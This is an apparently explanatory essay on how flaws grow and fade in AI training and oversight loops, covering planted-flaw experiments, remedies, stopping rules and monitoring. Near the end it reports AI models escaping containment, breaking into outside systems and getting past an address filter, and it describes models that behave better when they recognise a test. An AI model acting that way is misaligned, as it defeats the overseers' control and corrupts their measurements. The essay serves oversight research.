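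There is some evidence of a continuing source of cheating. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up at most about 3% of the other agents whose behaviour Vaid measured, so they cannot account for all of the cheating in the first round. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, even though no one had cheated before them. The honest agents in the networks failed the test every round, which could have kept prompting others to cheat.

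When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This was not a recovery from the first outbreak, because the task was new and agents may be less likely to cheat on some problems than on others. To observe recovery, Vaid would have to remove the planted cheater partway through the first problem and follow the same network for more rounds.

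## Measuring and limiting transient growth in an AI loop

A test for transient growth in a training loop needs a one-time disturbance. Developers would introduce a flaw of known size and track its effects until they faded.

### Planting a known flaw

The experiment compares two copies of the same loop, which developers run in isolation and never release.

1. Developers plant a flaw in one copy, for example by making the reward model add half a point to every confident answer.
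2. Both copies go through a full round, with the usual training, audits and repairs.
3. Developers measure the same variables in both, such as how much of the bonus remains and how often the model is confidently wrong.
4. They subtract the clean copy's figures from the flawed copy's and divide by the size of the flaw. This gives one column of the loop's matrix.
5. They repeat the process with other flaws, in the training data or the overseer, until they have a column for every variable.

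In the example loop, planting a flaw of size 1 would give the column (0.8, 2), and training one unit of misbehaviour directly into the model would give (0, 0.8). These two columns make up the matrix, whose largest singular value is 2.28.

Running both copies for several rounds is better than extrapolating from one round, because small errors in the estimates compound. If developers estimated the decay factors as 0.75 or 0.85 instead of 0.8, they would predict a peak of 3.4 or 5.3 instead of 4.1. Running the real loop for four rounds gives the columns (0.41, 4.10) and (0, 0.41) directly, with a largest singular value of 4.14.

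The result is a lower limit on what the loop can do, because it covers only combinations of flaws that someone thought to plant.

### What can distort the estimate

Suppose each measurement of misbehaviour has a random error of about 0.1, where 1 is the acceptable limit. The difference between the two copies then has an error of about 0.14. A single pair of runs with a planted flaw of 1 is enough to estimate the coupling of 2 to within about 0.14, while a planted flaw of 0.1 requires 100 pairs for the same precision.

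Planting large flaws therefore saves money, but the linear approximation holds only for small ones. The usual check is to plant a flaw half the size and see whether the effects halve. This check covers only the range of sizes tested, so developers need to plant flaws as large as the ones they are worried about. In the variant of the example loop where training stops removing misbehaviour above 1, flaws of 0.1 and 0.2 have exactly proportional effects that fade completely, but a flaw of 0.25 does permanent damage.

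Tracking more variables creates a different problem, because random errors in a large matrix look like amplification. A loop might have 100 variables that don't affect one another, each shrinking to 0.8 of its size every round. If each entry of the estimated matrix has an error of 0.02, standard results on random matrices put the largest singular value at about 1.09, so the loop would appear to amplify some disturbance. Developers can guard against this by finding the disturbance that appears to grow most in one set of runs and measuring its growth in a fresh set.

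A missing variable can make a stable loop look unstable. If developers record only misbehaviour in the example loop, they see it go from 2 to 3.2 and may conclude that it grows by 60% a round. Including the previous round solves part of the problem, since misbehaviour in this loop always follows

b(next) = 1.6b − 0.64b(previous).

Developers can recover both eigenvalues from this rule, but not the coupling, because they can't tell from misbehaviour alone how large the original flaw was. A planted-flaw experiment removes this obstacle because they know the flaw's size.

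### A matrix fitted inside a transformer

Dynamic mode decomposition is an established way to fit such a matrix. It takes many pairs of states, one before and one after a step, and finds the matrix that predicts the second state from the first with the smallest total squared error. Kim and colleagues apply it to the signals entering and leaving each layer of an untrained transformer. Each pair comes from a different input, so one pass through the network supplies all the data.

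The matrix describes how a layer transforms signals. Kim and colleagues use it to calculate the share of eigenvalues with absolute values between 0.90 and 1.05, where signals and noise pass through with little damping. Given one configuration that diverged and one that did not, this share correctly predicts which one diverged 99.5% of the time. Adding a penalty on these eigenvalues cut the divergence rate from 66.7% to 12.5% in a difficult setting with high learning rates and no normalisation layers.

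Eigenvalues above 1 were a less reliable sign. One common transformer design had some of them but never diverged in the experiments.

Two of the paper's safeguards would also be useful in a training loop. The first compares the error of the fit with the size of the change the matrix is supposed to explain, which shows where a linear description is unreliable. The second discards eigenvalues that fit the data badly.

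However, the method's units would need to change. Kim and colleagues first rescale the signals so that they vary equally in every direction. In an alignment loop, this would make a variable's weight depend on how much it fluctuates, when the weight should reflect harm. Data would also be much harder to collect. Fitting a matrix for 100 variables takes at least 100 independent pairs, and each pair would require a round of training instead of one more input.

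### Warnings of a tipping point that is not there

Developers might hope to watch a loop's ordinary fluctuations instead of planting flaws in it. Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is approaching a tipping point, where its equilibrium loses stability. As the system gets closer, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations get larger and each measurement becomes more like the one before.

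*Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows that a non-normal system driven by noise can produce all of these signs far from any tipping point. The signs come and go even when the matrix never changes. They are stronger and last longer if the system becomes more non-normal while its eigenvalues stay the same.

Suppose each round of the example loop adds independent random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1, to both the flaw and the misbehaviour. The table shows what someone who recorded only misbehaviour would find as the coupling rises.

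| Coupling | Standard deviation of misbehaviour | Correlation between successive rounds | Apparent half-life of a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 10 rounds |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 25 rounds |

Both eigenvalues are 0.8 in every row. But an analyst who assumed the last loop had only one variable would think its eigenvalue was close to the limit of 1, because the correlation equals the eigenvalue in a one-variable loop.

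An analyst who raised this alarm would be wrong about the eigenvalues but right that the loop is fragile. With a coupling of 2, a feedback of only 0.02 from misbehaviour to the flaw is enough to make the loop unstable. Troude and colleagues also argue that systems with more than one variable pass through a stage of temporary amplification on the way to a real tipping point. A perfectly normal system would be an exception. As one variable's recovery rate approaches zero, ever weaker couplings are enough to cause growth.

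Near a real tipping point, developers need to make the system recover faster, but in a strongly coupled loop they may do better to weaken the coupling. Troude and colleagues propose measuring how closely the system's state lines up with the direction it amplifies. They tested their ideas on recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures and reported clear signs of non-normal dynamics. They also note that the standard warning signs are sensitive to the length of the time window and to how analysts remove long-term trends.

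Planting a flaw gives a more direct answer when influence runs one way. In the last row of the table, a flaw and misbehaviour planted without a flaw each shrink by a fifth per round, so neither variable recovers slowly by itself.

### Which changes lower the peak?

Once developers have estimated the matrix, they can calculate a remedy's effect before implementing it. The next table shows the effects of several remedies on the example loop, starting from a flaw of 1 and a perfectly behaved model.

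| Change | Peak misbehaviour | Rounds above the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.10 | 16 |
| All changes per round are half as large | 3.87 | 33 |
| Only the model's changes are half as large | 2.69 | 20 |
| Audits remove half the flaw per round instead of a fifth | 2.60 | 8 |
| Coupling is 1 instead of 2 | 2.05 | 11 |

Smaller steps hardly lower the peak if they slow everything equally. With steps half as large, the loop follows nearly the same path at half the speed, and even infinitely small steps would leave a peak of 3.68. Smaller steps do give developers more rounds to notice a problem. To lower the peak substantially, the model has to learn more slowly while audits continue at full speed, but this also slows everything else the model learns.

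Faster audits shorten the period of high misbehaviour most. Removing half of the misbehaviour per round, instead of half of the flaw, would have exactly the same effect on the peak and its duration. Neither change affects the first round, when misbehaviour reaches 2 before any correction can act.

Weakening the coupling lowers misbehaviour in the first round. For example, a developer could take half of the reward from the flawed overseer and half from another source. But the model would then learn only half as much from the first overseer's correct judgements, and the second source may have its own flaws. If both overseers favour confident answers, mixing them does not reduce that bias.

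Developers could also monitor the flaw itself, because misbehaviour is a late signal. They would have to catch any flaw above about 0.18, the limit that follows from the weight of 5.6, so they would need more sensitive audits and would have to accept more false alarms.

### Feedback designed around the transient

Control engineers can also tune a controller to reduce a system's largest transient. *Optimizing the Kreiss constant* compares several ways to do this on a test system with seven variables, one measurement and four control inputs.

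| What the design minimises | Largest amplification | Reactivity | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreiss constant | 42.8 | 656 | 32 seconds |
| Difference from a well-behaved reference system | 44.4 | 621 | 1.7 seconds |
| Worst-case energy of the response | 57.1 | 686 | 4.7 seconds |
| Reactivity | 1,208 | 502 | 1.3 seconds |

The paper gives 680.4 as both the largest amplification without control and the uncontrolled reactivity. One of the two may be an error, but the comparison between the four designs doesn't depend on it. The design with the lowest reactivity has by far the worst transient. An earlier and more complicated controller had achieved 109.2.

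The design in the second row may be the most useful in practice, because it performs almost as well with about a twentieth of the computing time. All four designs needed limits on how fast the controlled system could respond because, according to *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, optimising performance alone tends to produce unacceptably forceful controllers.

Feedback can also widen a basin of attraction. The same paper applies feedback to the two-variable model of turbulence with R = 25, in which a disturbance above 0.00042 never dies out without feedback. The feedback lowered the Kreiss constant from 4.36 to about 1, and disturbances of up to 0.01, about 24 times the old threshold, then shrank steadily to zero.

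In a later paper, Apkarian and Noll extend the method to disturbances that keep arriving, and to the response of chosen variables. This fits AI oversight better, since developers care about how much a flaw raises misbehaviour rather than about the combined size of the flaw and the misbehaviour. However, a normal matrix no longer rules out transient growth when only chosen variables are measured. In one of their examples, two independent quantities decay as e⁻ᵗ and e⁻²ᵗ. The matrix is normal, but the difference between the quantities rises from zero to 0.25 before decaying. If harm depended on that difference, a normal loop could still have a harmful peak.

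The main difficulty for AI developers would be knowing their system accurately enough. The engineers started with the exact matrix of their system, but developers would have to tune corrections to an estimate, and a fragile loop tolerates only small errors.

### Holding releases, stopping and pausing

A developer who cannot lower the peak can keep it away from users by holding back each release until the deviation has faded, which takes 16 rounds in the example loop. To tell when it has faded, the developer has to check the flaw as well as the model's behaviour, because the behaviour is perfect at the start. If the loop learns from its users, the developer cannot hold back releases entirely, but can release to a small group and accept less data.

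A stopping rule can apply to the predicted path instead of the current state. Suppose an audit finds a flaw of 0.2 and misbehaviour of 0.5, half the acceptable level of 1. The matrix predicts misbehaviour of 0.8, 0.96 and then 1.02 over the next three rounds, so the rule would stop the loop now. A rule based only on the latest model or the long-run limit would let it continue. If the estimated coupling is too high, however, the predictive rule will cause unnecessary stops.

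Stopping the loop also suspends the training that removes misbehaviour, so it doesn't repair anything. If developers pause the example loop at its peak of 4.10 and restart it unchanged, misbehaviour takes another 13 rounds to fall to an acceptable level. It takes seven rounds if they remove the remaining flaw during the pause, and none if they also restore a model from before the flaw.

### Pauses at OpenAI

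OpenAI has paused training several times in 2026. In July, one of its research models escaped containment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

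A second escape followed on September 20, when an agent working on a search task found a gap in the internet address filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after 2.5 hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and used the time to add blocks in two independent layers.

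OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. The company's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system fails. The halt works even if a researcher's program has no stop function of its own.

Deciding whether to halt now takes much longer than the halt itself. Under the August policy, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model output it covers.

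These measures suit sudden misbehaviour by an agent. The monitors check for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. A reward model that slightly favours flattery probably wouldn't trigger the monitors, and its effects could take several rounds to appear.

Two other practices come closer to limiting growth along the path. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. A peak before public release can still do harm, because models used by staff can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier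 reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, an aspiration. A safety case that estimated how far known flaws could grow in the next few rounds would be a stopping rule of the kind described above.

### When the model recognises the test

Every remedy that responds to measurements needs tests that reflect how a model behaves in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. More capable models are also better at recognising when they are being tested.

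A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model looked for signs that such suspicion changed what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

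If models behave better when they suspect a test, developers will underestimate the coupling. Suppose tests find only a quarter of the misbehaviour in the example loop. The measured coupling is then 0.5 instead of 2, and the peak is 1.02 instead of 4.10, barely above the acceptable level. The eigenvalues would still be 0.8, so a check on long-run stability would not reveal the error.

Developers could calibrate their tests with another planted flaw, by training a model to misbehave in a known share of cases and counting how many the tests find. Even this may overestimate how much misbehavior the tests catch, because a model trained to misbehave openly is probably easier to catch than one that has learned to behave well when it suspects a test.
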